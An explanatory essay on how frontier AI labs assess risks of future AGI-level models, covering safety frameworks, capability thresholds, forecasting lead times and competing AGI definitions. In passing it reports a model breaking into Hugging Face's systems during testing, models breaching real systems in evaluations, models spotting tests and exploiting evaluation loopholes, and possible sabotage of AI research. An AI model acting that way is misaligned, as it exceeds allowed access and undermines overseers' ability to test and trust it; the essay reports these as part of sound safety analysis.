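# AGI-level capabilities as a target for forward-looking safety assessment at frontier AI labs

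## What forward-looking safety assessment is

Forward-looking safety assessment is the practice of judging the risks of AI models that do not exist yet, so that protections are ready when the models arrive. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do this for their own future models. In October 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Mądry, whose remit ran from the models OpenAI would build in the near future "to those with AGI-level capabilities". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI had earlier described as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Definitions differ, but AGI-level capabilities are roughly abilities that match or exceed those of skilled people across most cognitive work.

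The team's job was to "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against" catastrophic risks. OpenAI named four areas: persuasion tailored to the individual; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. A lab can track and evaluate risks using the models it already has, but forecasting requires an estimate of when a dangerous ability will appear, and protection requires a defence that is ready before then.

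### Evidence about a model nobody has built

A lab cannot test a model it has not trained. Anthropic (2023) faced this problem when it borrowed graded safety levels from biology. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist today, whereas the higher AI levels describe systems that "have never been built before". Around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic compared AI development to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Unlike car makers, who choose a top speed and build for it, AI developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it.

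Assessors use threat models, tests of current models and forecasts. A threat model describes what a future model would have to be able to do before it could cause a disaster. Tests measure how much of that ability current models already have, and forecasts estimate when models will have the rest. None of these is much use alone. A score of 40 percent on a hacking test means little until somebody has worked out which hacking skills lead to serious harm, and a frightening scenario is a poor guide to spending until somebody has estimated how far off it is.

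It is hard to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it fails, because it scores zero whether it fell one step short or a hundred. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes two ways Google DeepMind's researchers had tried to address this. They developed techniques for estimating how close a model is to success, and they collected predictions about future capabilities from a team of expert forecasters.

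### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a frontier lab expects a future model to be able to do the lab's research without human direction: choose the experiments, write the code, train the next model and interpret the results.

A *threat model* is a specific account of how a capability could lead to serious harm, and this capability has at least two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes a loop in which an AI system improves itself, becomes better at doing so, and gains abilities faster than people can anticipate or react to. Anthropic's first policy dealt with theft. Stealing the weights of such a model (the numbers that make up the trained system) would give the thief the equivalent of a research staff, which Anthropic described as a "massive boost to a malicious AI development program". Strong security around the weights would prevent theft but not a runaway loop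 inside the lab. Labs also quantify serious harm, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that requires stronger protection once a model reaches it. OpenAI's 2023 threshold for the research model was the ability to conduct AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and confirming a way to get twice as much out of the same computing power. Labs can set different thresholds. One criterion in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether models could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost.

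An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a sample scorecard with invented results. The scorecard's evaluation for this capability consisted of long research-engineering tasks, such as finding savings in training or fixing bugs that make models perform worse, and the imaginary model completed none of them. OpenAI planned to run its real evaluations on versions of a model with no protections and with extra training for the misuse in question, to see the worst case it knew how to produce.

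A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk, such as restricting access to the weights, limiting use to trusted customers, training the model to refuse certain requests, or monitoring what the model does. A lab's *safety framework* is its published policy on which capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. A *system card* is the report a lab publishes with a particular model, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Outsiders often learn from it which thresholds the lab thinks the model has reached.

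*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the lab that built it, before or without public release. Many risks grow when customers get access, but a model that does AI research would work inside the lab, next to the code and computers that produce its successor. Assessing it only just before release would be too late. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it would extend its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that can greatly accelerate AI research (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate protections for the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages.

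### Where the frameworks came from

ARC Evals, an evaluation group at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposed the idea of such a policy in 2023. The group later became the independent organisation METR. Anthropic was the first major lab to adopt one, and its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter requirements than the level below. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 and wrote detailed rules only for levels 2 and 3. For higher levels it offered only rough guesses, which it expected to change. One early guess for level 4 was a model that could do AI research by itself. Anthropic promised to define each of these higher levels before it trained a model at the level below, and to pause training whenever its protections were inadequate for a model's abilities.

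The policy also used a safety margin to look a short way ahead with tests alone. Models grow stronger during training, and testing takes time, so a lab can overshoot a threshold between tests. Anthropic measured growth in *effective compute*, roughly the amount of computing a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It promised to test at every fourfold increase, and it aimed to set its tests to trigger about a factor of six in effective compute before the level that worried it. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the tests would have at most four times the effective compute at the next round, leaving a margin of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. That margin depends on the lab knowing where the dangerous level lies, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what a model can do. The company also promised to forecast each new model's capabilities before training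 began, including the likelihood of reaching the next level. Those forecasts were meant to inform its executives and board and did not bind the company to act.

In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a US Senate forum on December 6, 2023, that his team would forecast how risks would develop so that the company could prepare its defences "ahead of time". OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework on December 18. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each risk area low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards, and would continue developing only models that scored high or lower. Forecasting was meant to provide enough lead time to build safeguards before they were needed. Securing a company against theft is slow, and a lab that starts only after a positive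 test will finish after the model is already dangerous.

OpenAI's rules applied to risk levels that a model had reached or that the company forecast it would reach. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting a model, updates its estimates, and projects that cybersecurity risk will reach the critical level within six months, once a new model finishes training. An internal advisory group and the chief executive agree. Although no test has yet shown a critical capability, the company stops training the new model until safeguards can bring the risk back down to high, and tightens security in the meantime.

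Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in severe harm in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to warn it before a model reached a threshold. Dragan and colleagues wrote that models at the time could not yet pose these risks, and they aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025.

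Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish policies of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, and nine of those policies include capability thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act build on these policies.

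All three labs have rewritten their original frameworks. Anthropic issued a second version in October 2024 and a third in February 2026, and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. When explaining the third version, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind published its third version in September 2025 and added lower warning levels in April 2026.

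OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its safety framework made AI self-improvement, the capability in the running example, a separate category and dropped persuasion. Roughly 70 percent of entrants to an OpenAI contest for finding overlooked risks had stressed the danger of persuasion, but the 2025 framework lists it neither as a tracked area nor as one for further research. Anyone assessing future models should expect the list of risks to change as the models do. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework again, and also disclosed a temporary pause in some training.

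*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

### How near the target may be

The strongest models of late 2026 browse the web, write and run code, operate computers and carry out long sequences of actions on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Critical is the top level of a scale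 that OpenAI drew up less than three years earlier, although the company had since narrowed the level's definition from all software to many hardened critical systems. The warning was also short, at least in public. OpenAI's imaginary case of 2023 had allowed six months, but its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, cited evaluations from the preceding few days. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing, and that Anthropic found its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting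 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In biology, Anthropic's models already passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly by February 2026.

### The steps of an assessment

1. Give the reasons for assessing early, so that the lab will spend money and time on a model it does not yet have.
2. Decide what "AGI-level" means, precisely enough that two assessors looking at the same model would agree.
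3. Turn that meaning into capability thresholds, each tied to a threat model and to something a test can measure.
4. Measure how close current models come to each threshold when they perform at their best.
5. Forecast when a model will cross each threshold, using measured trends, expert judgment and models of AI progress.
6. Build the safeguards before that date, and put them into force, or stop, when a model may have crossed.

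## Why labs assess models that do not yet exist

For most new technologies, the usual way to handle risk is to release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, recommends this "observe and mitigate" approach for most AI risks, because precautions taken before anyone understands a technology can backfire. It makes an exception for incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, because even the first one would do unacceptable harm. Manhattan Project scientists, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation.

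Four arguments extend that exception to AI models that no lab has trained yet.

### Slow safeguards and fast models

The most practical argument is that some safeguards take longer to build than a lab takes to produce its next dangerous model. A lab that waits for a test to reveal the danger must then run the model unprotected or hold it back until the safeguards are ready. To avoid both, a lab has to start building them before any test shows they are needed.

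Only some safeguards are slow to build. To protect a model's weights from theft, for example, Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can access them alone. This requires building interfaces through which researchers can do their ordinary work, then hardening those interfaces against attack. But they favour "anytime" measures, which a lab can add quickly to its existing training methods. A lab depends less on forecasts if it can build more of its protection this way.

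At least one good example supports the premise that models advance quickly. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that AI models "may soon be capable of cyberattacks". About 17 months later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. If a lab had started work on a safeguard when the paper came out and needed 18 months to build it, it would have finished about a month too late.

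Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and a lab expects one of its models to cross the relevant threshold between 12 and 36 months from now, with every date in that range equally likely. If work starts today, the safeguard will be ready in month 18. There is a 25 percent chance that the model crosses the threshold before then, because 6 of the 24 months in the range come before month 18. More generally, a lab that accepts a probability *p* of being late needs the safeguard by month 12 + 24*p*, and must start 18 months before that.

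| Accepted chance of being late | Safeguard ready by | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | month 12 | 6 months ago |
| 10% | month 14.4 | 3.6 months ago |
| 25% | month 18 | today |
| 50% | month 24 | in 6 months |
| 75% | month 30 | in 12 months |

A lab that plans for the middle of the forecast would wait six months before starting an 18-month safeguard project, and would have a 50 percent chance of finishing late. If it is late, the gap in protection averages six months and could last twelve. A lab that starts today has the same 50 percent chance of being late if the project takes 24 months instead of 18. A lab that has not started and will accept only a 10 percent chance must finish within 14.4 months, or commit to holding the model back if the model reaches the threshold first.

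A lab can set its tolerance for finishing a safeguard late by comparing the loss from being late with the loss from being early. Suppose each month a finished safeguard sits unused counts as a loss of 1 unit, and each month a dangerous model runs without it counts as a loss of 9. The lab minimizes its expected loss by accepting a 10 percent chance of being late. At that point, finishing a month later would avoid a loss of 1 unit with 90 percent probability and add a loss of 9 units with 10 percent probability, so the two cancel out. If the ratio is 3 to 1, the right tolerance is 25 percent. For a catastrophe, the ratio may be in the thousands, which pushes the tolerance towards zero. The start date then depends almost entirely on the earliest date in the forecast, which is often the hardest part to estimate.

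### Danger before release

A model can do damage as soon as somebody runs or steals it. Labs run their models before customers have access, so a safety check just before release comes after the risk has begun.

A model can do harm before it is released, as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, gives unauthorised access to outside databases as an example of a risk that was recently hypothetical and is now documented. Models that do AI research pose another danger inside the lab. Shah and colleagues point out that a model with goals its developers did not intend could sabotage that research, and that the sabotage would be hard to catch when the research is new and difficult to verify.

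This argument supports earlier testing, but it does not show that labs need forecasts. A lab could test at intervals throughout training with a safety margin, as Anthropic planned to do in 2023, without estimating when a capability will appear. Forecasts become necessary when protections for internal use, such as a sealed test environment or monitoring of the lab's own AI agents, take longer to build than the interval between tests, so lead times remain the reason to look years ahead.

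### Promises made early

One argument holds that labs should write rules for delaying a model's release before they know how much those rules will cost them. Executives agree to such a rule more easily while the model is years away, because it costs the lab almost nothing then. Once the model is finished and rivals are about to release theirs, a delay means lost revenue and perhaps a weaker market position. If the rule is already public by then, breaking it is embarrassing.

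All three labs have rewritten their early frameworks. OpenAI narrowed its critical level for cybersecurity, but it also paused some training in 2026. Revisions can reflect learning, since people write early rules when they know least, but an outsider will struggle to tell whether a lab has learned something or given in to pressure. Shah and colleagues warn that one lab's restraint may achieve little, because a criminal can switch to a less secure model from another company.

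Early promises seem to need outside enforcement. California's *SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier AI, requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. A developer can still weaken its framework, but within 30 days of any material change it must publish the new version and justify the change.

### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Labs face the same choice when they decide which safeguards to develop.

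The argument for acting early is that the only conclusive evidence of a severe risk may be the disaster itself, and a safeguard built afterwards cannot undo it. This justifies some action on incomplete evidence, but it does not establish how much a lab should spend or which of many imaginable disasters it should prepare for.

In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Some of that effort was wasted if the models were harmless, but waiting for proof of danger would have been much worse if they were not. Waiting may also give a lab less evidence than it hopes for. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed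 before release.

Shah and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma by sorting risks according to whether researchers can see how a dangerous ability would arise from foreseeable improvements. If they can, the lab works on safeguards now. If they cannot, it waits for more evidence, because designing a safeguard is much easier once people know how the ability will arise. Waiting is safe only if some warning comes before the risk arrives. Google DeepMind is therefore preparing for AI systems that do the same kind of AI research as people, but has deferred work on systems that edit their own weights and on superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level.

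### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Whether a warning will come depends on how AI develops. Shah and colleagues state five assumptions about this and give their evidence for each.

**The current paradigm continues.** In DeepMind's AGI safety paper, the current paradigm means more computing power and data, learning and search as the ways to use them, and better algorithms. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, and the authors thought this could plausibly continue until 2030. Samuel Albanie, a co-author, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that replacing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would not end the paradigm, but that building AI by copying human brains would. If progress within the paradigm stalls, labs will have wasted some work, but the danger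 will also shrink. If something else replaces the paradigm, many of their plans will no longer fit.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" finds no principled reason why AI would stop improving at human level. In chess, AI is already far beyond it. The best program in 2024 had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, which gives the program an expected win rate of 98.8 percent. The paper concludes that human reviewers cannot oversee superhuman systems unaided and will need AI to help them. Forward-looking assessment needs only the weaker claim that models can reach the particular threshold in question. Helping a novice build a weapon, for example, does not require superhuman ability.

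Labs have reason to assess AGI-level capabilities in advance because these could plausibly arrive soon. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" treats it as plausible, but not settled, that by 2030 a system will match the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Confident predictions have failed before. In 1960, the AI researcher Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. But assessing early requires only that an early date be plausible. If labs knew that a capability was forty years away, they could put off a safeguard that takes 18 months to build.

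**Progress may accelerate.** A simple economic model shows when AI systems that do AI research would set off a runaway loop of improvement. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*, so that the research effort is *cA*. Then

*dA/dt = θ c<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1 + λ − β</sup>*

where *θ* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *λ* is greater than *β*, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. Shah and colleagues cite estimates of the ratio *λ/β* by Erdil and colleagues, who found 0.83 for chess software, with a standard error of 0.15. In other areas, including computer vision, the median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model is also wrong in both directions. It leaves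 out experiments that need a lot of computing power, which makes growth look too fast, and it ignores the building of new computers, which makes growth look too slow. The authors conclude only that runaway growth is plausible. The case for early assessment survives without it, but acceleration would leave less time to act.

The assumption of approximately continuous progress is that general abilities will rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. It allows for surprises that are rare, moderate in size and confined to a narrow skill, but rules out a model going from incapable to reliable across many skills in a single step. One study cited in support predicted scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. This is only mildly reassuring, since a predicted score of 40 percent could turn out to be 20 or 60.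 Sudden jumps on single tasks do occur, although the way researchers score the tests explains some of them.

Forward-looking assessment depends most on continuity in AI progress. Without it, a lab could learn little about its next model by testing today's, and could not usefully predict from trends when an ability would appear. A new model could exceed any safety margin, and a risk that the lab had deferred could arrive without warning. The lab would need protection against every imaginable ability before each larger training run, which Shah and colleagues concede becomes economically infeasible when progress is completely unpredictable. Threat models would still help identify which abilities matter, but the lab would have to take very broad precautions or not train the model.

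Even if continuity holds, acceleration can leave a lab too little time to prepare a slow safeguard, because continuity is relative to the inputs to AI progress, not to calendar time. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to prepare and a lab's total research effort, including work by AI, doubles every 12 months. The lab must then start when its effort is about a third of what it will be when the dangerous model arrives. If effort doubles every 3 months, the lab must start when its effort is one sixty-fourth of that level. Albanie accepted this problem when Filan pressed him on it. He said that safety checks would become more and more frequent, and that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work. If the lab could not become confident enough in those arrangements, he said, progress would have to stop.

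### What the rules now require

The European Union's rules come closest to requiring companies to forecast. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign the Code to sort serious risks into tiers. For each risk, a signatory must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a time range, such as "12 to 36 months", or a probability distribution. The company must justify the estimate, state its assumptions and uncertainties, and describe the safeguards each tier will require.

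The Code of Practice is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's binding AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Once a model is on the market, signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, taking into account how they expect to develop and use models over the following 12 months. They must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming a framework or an update. Signatories are still working out how to make the estimates. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which they considered combining different companies' estimates into a view of the whole industry. A combined figure would help a company keep its plans confidential, but it could also hide that one lab is well ahead of the rest.

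California's law is binding but less forward-looking. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It requires them to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and how they review their assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and send the state summaries of those assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law covers foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its requirements for what a framework must cover do not include an estimate of when a future model will reach a threshold, so a lab could meet them by considering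 only the models it already has.

Ziosi presents the California law as a response to the evidence dilemma because it makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. The Illinois law and New York's amended RAISE Act both take effect on January 1, 2027, and define catastrophic risk in almost the same way as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois will also require frameworks to cover internal use, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

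### Objections to assessing early

Some critics say that focusing on future dangers draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. The *International AI Safety Report* offers some evidence of this. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues reply that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, consider the broader concerns. This division of labour is fair if those bodies have enough money and influence to do their part. Some work also addresses both current and future harms. For example, a lab that monitors its models for signs of a future catastrophe can use the same system to catch ordinary fraud. But researchers who study hypothetical models still have less time to study current ones.

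Another complaint is that early assessment presents speculation as science. Forecasts of AI have a poor record, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and a precise-looking probability may be only a guess. The best defence is to say openly which parts are guesses. Shah and colleagues do this fairly well when they name the findings that would prove an assumption wrong and say which plans they would then drop. In the worked example above, the 25 percent chance of being late comes entirely from the assumption that every date between month 12 and month 36 is equally likely, so an assessor who reports the percentage without that assumption deserves the criticism.

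Labs also have a commercial motive to talk about dangerous future models, because a warning about a product's power also advertises the product. Shah and colleagues devote several pages of their safety plan to the benefits of AGI, and cite an estimate that using it to raise living standards worldwide would be worth about $13,500 trillion. This motive is a good reason to give more weight to costly actions, such as delaying a model, than to statements, though it does not make a warning false. California prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an inflated forecast would be difficult to punish. Independent experts with access to the lab's evidence offer a better check.

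The objection that bears most directly on a lab's spending is that the lab may design safeguards for the wrong system. Google DeepMind's approach to misuse assumes that dangerous abilities will appear in large models that a few companies control. Shah and colleagues describe how that assumption could fail. If a dangerous ability came from several easily copied components working together, a criminal could rebuild whichever component carried the safeguard and leave the safeguard out. A lab can limit its losses by starting with protections that suit many kinds of AI, such as secure computers, access controls and monitoring, and leaving specialised ones until the design of the dangerous model is clearer. But a specialised safeguard can take 18 months to build, so a lab that waits for a clear design may start too late.

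## Deciding what counts as AGI-level

A lab that prepares safeguards for AGI-level models has to decide which models would count. People have used the term "AGI" for almost thirty years without agreeing on what qualifies. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Most definitions since then are based on what a system can do rather than how it works. They differ on which tasks matter, whom to compare the system with, and how many of the tasks it has to master.

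### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To check whether a model meets this definition, an assessor would need a list of tasks and their economic value, results for the model and for people on those tasks, and evidence that the model worked with little help. The charter provides none of these. "Most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most wages paid, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones.

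Whether a system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI can depend on whether physical work counts. Suppose 40 percent of a country's wages pay for mainly physical work, and a system outperforms people at work that earns 80 percent of the rest. The system then covers 48 percent of all wages, just short of "most". If physical work is excluded, it covers 80 percent and easily passes that threshold. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine definitions of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) infer that OpenAI did not have physical work in mind, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

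Other organisations have adjusted the wording. METR's *AGI*, a short overview, uses the term for AI that could take over "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", even difficult projects that last months. The research organisation RAND defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. This definition drops the charter's autonomy requirement and includes systems that only match humans. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that such choices can move forecast dates by decades.

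People already measure economic value, but Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price, and that a system produces no value until it is used. The second problem is serious for safety assessors, who need a verdict before release. A model that a lab keeps to itself earns nothing from customers but may still be dangerous. Morris and colleagues therefore want definitions to rest on what a system could do, whether or not anybody has deployed it.

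### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

In their agreements, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. That is far easier to check than whether an AI is "human-level". But profit is a poor sign of general ability, as Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI*, since a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

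An October 2025 revision to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tasked an independent expert panel with verifying any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On February 27, 2026, the companies stated jointly that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". Two months later they changed the agreement again. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* states that OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the agreement, interprets that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI to determine its own obligations.

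The contract therefore gives an assessor no test to apply today. Its history is also a reason not to base a legal duty on the term "AGI". Two companies with ample legal resources and a strong interest in getting the definition right tried a profit figure and a panel, then arranged their payments so that they needed neither.

### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues grade systems on two scales. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it performs that well, and is either narrow or general. A general system handles a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as knowing when to ask for help.

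| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | Emerging AGI: ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | Competent AGI: not yet achieved |
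| 3: Expert | At least 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | Expert AGI: not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI: not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

The examples date from 2023. A system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent (Level 2) AGI may be superhuman at some tasks. Morris and colleagues think that Level 2 best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Level 4.

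The percentiles count only people who have the skill in question. Filan pointed out to Samuel Albanie that anybody who learns the basics of juggling is already better than 99 percent of people. Albanie answered that he would compare a juggling system only with people who can juggle, perhaps with three balls. This approach still requires someone to choose a minimum skill level for each task.

The choice of comparison group makes a large difference for rare skills. Suppose a share *s* of adults can program, and everybody who cannot program does worse than everybody who can. A model at percentile *p* among programmers then stands at

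1 − *s*(1 − *p*)

among all adults. If 5 percent of adults can program, a model that merely equals the median programmer beats 97.5 percent of all adults. A model that beats 99 percent of all adults is only at the 80th percentile of programmers. Somebody who compared it with the whole population would call it Exceptional, while on the scale of Morris and colleagues it would not yet be Expert.

Breadth is defined much less precisely. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or say which of them are compulsory. They leave the required share of tasks to later research, though they expect it to be very high but below 100 percent, since people's abilities are uneven too. They do not propose a benchmark either, but they want one that testers keep extending with new tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the two values of generality,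 narrow and general, with five levels. The highest is an agent that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this change as a criticism of the all-or-nothing split between narrow and general. Five levels would be more useful to an assessor tracking progress, provided the start of each level could be defined.

Google DeepMind uses Level 4 as the planning target for its safety work. Shah and colleagues chose it partly for illustration. They explain that different severe harms depend on different capabilities, so no single level marks where severe risks begin. Their paper came out in the same week that Google (2025) told the public that AGI was AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which is closer to Level 2. The safety plan was aimed two levels higher than the system Google described to the public, though a reader of both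 could easily think they referred to the same one.

### Cognitive tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. They score systems on ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 points to qualify as AGI.

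| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The framework divides each ability further. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. A tester might give the model a grocery list one day and ask for it the next. The framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best material available at the time. Two testers can therefore reach different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

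The total can also mislead. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 percent on speed gets 9 points for it, even if it cannot retain anything new from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a system that scores 90 points overall but has a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to their plain average. The choice of average matters a great deal. The geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores, for example, would be zero because one of the scores is zero.

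Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A model with no lasting memory can reread a very long record of its earlier work, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. They regard these workarounds as signs that the underlying ability is missing, which is reasonable for comparing a machine with a human mind. For a safety assessment, though, a workaround counts if it works, because a model that attacks a hospital's network with the help of a notes file does the same damage as one that remembers its earlier work.

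Google DeepMind published its own framework in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg and Morris, list eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. A tester would

1. give the system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, checked by an independent third party;
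2. give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education;
3. plot the share of those people that the system outperforms on each faculty, with the uncertainty around each estimate.

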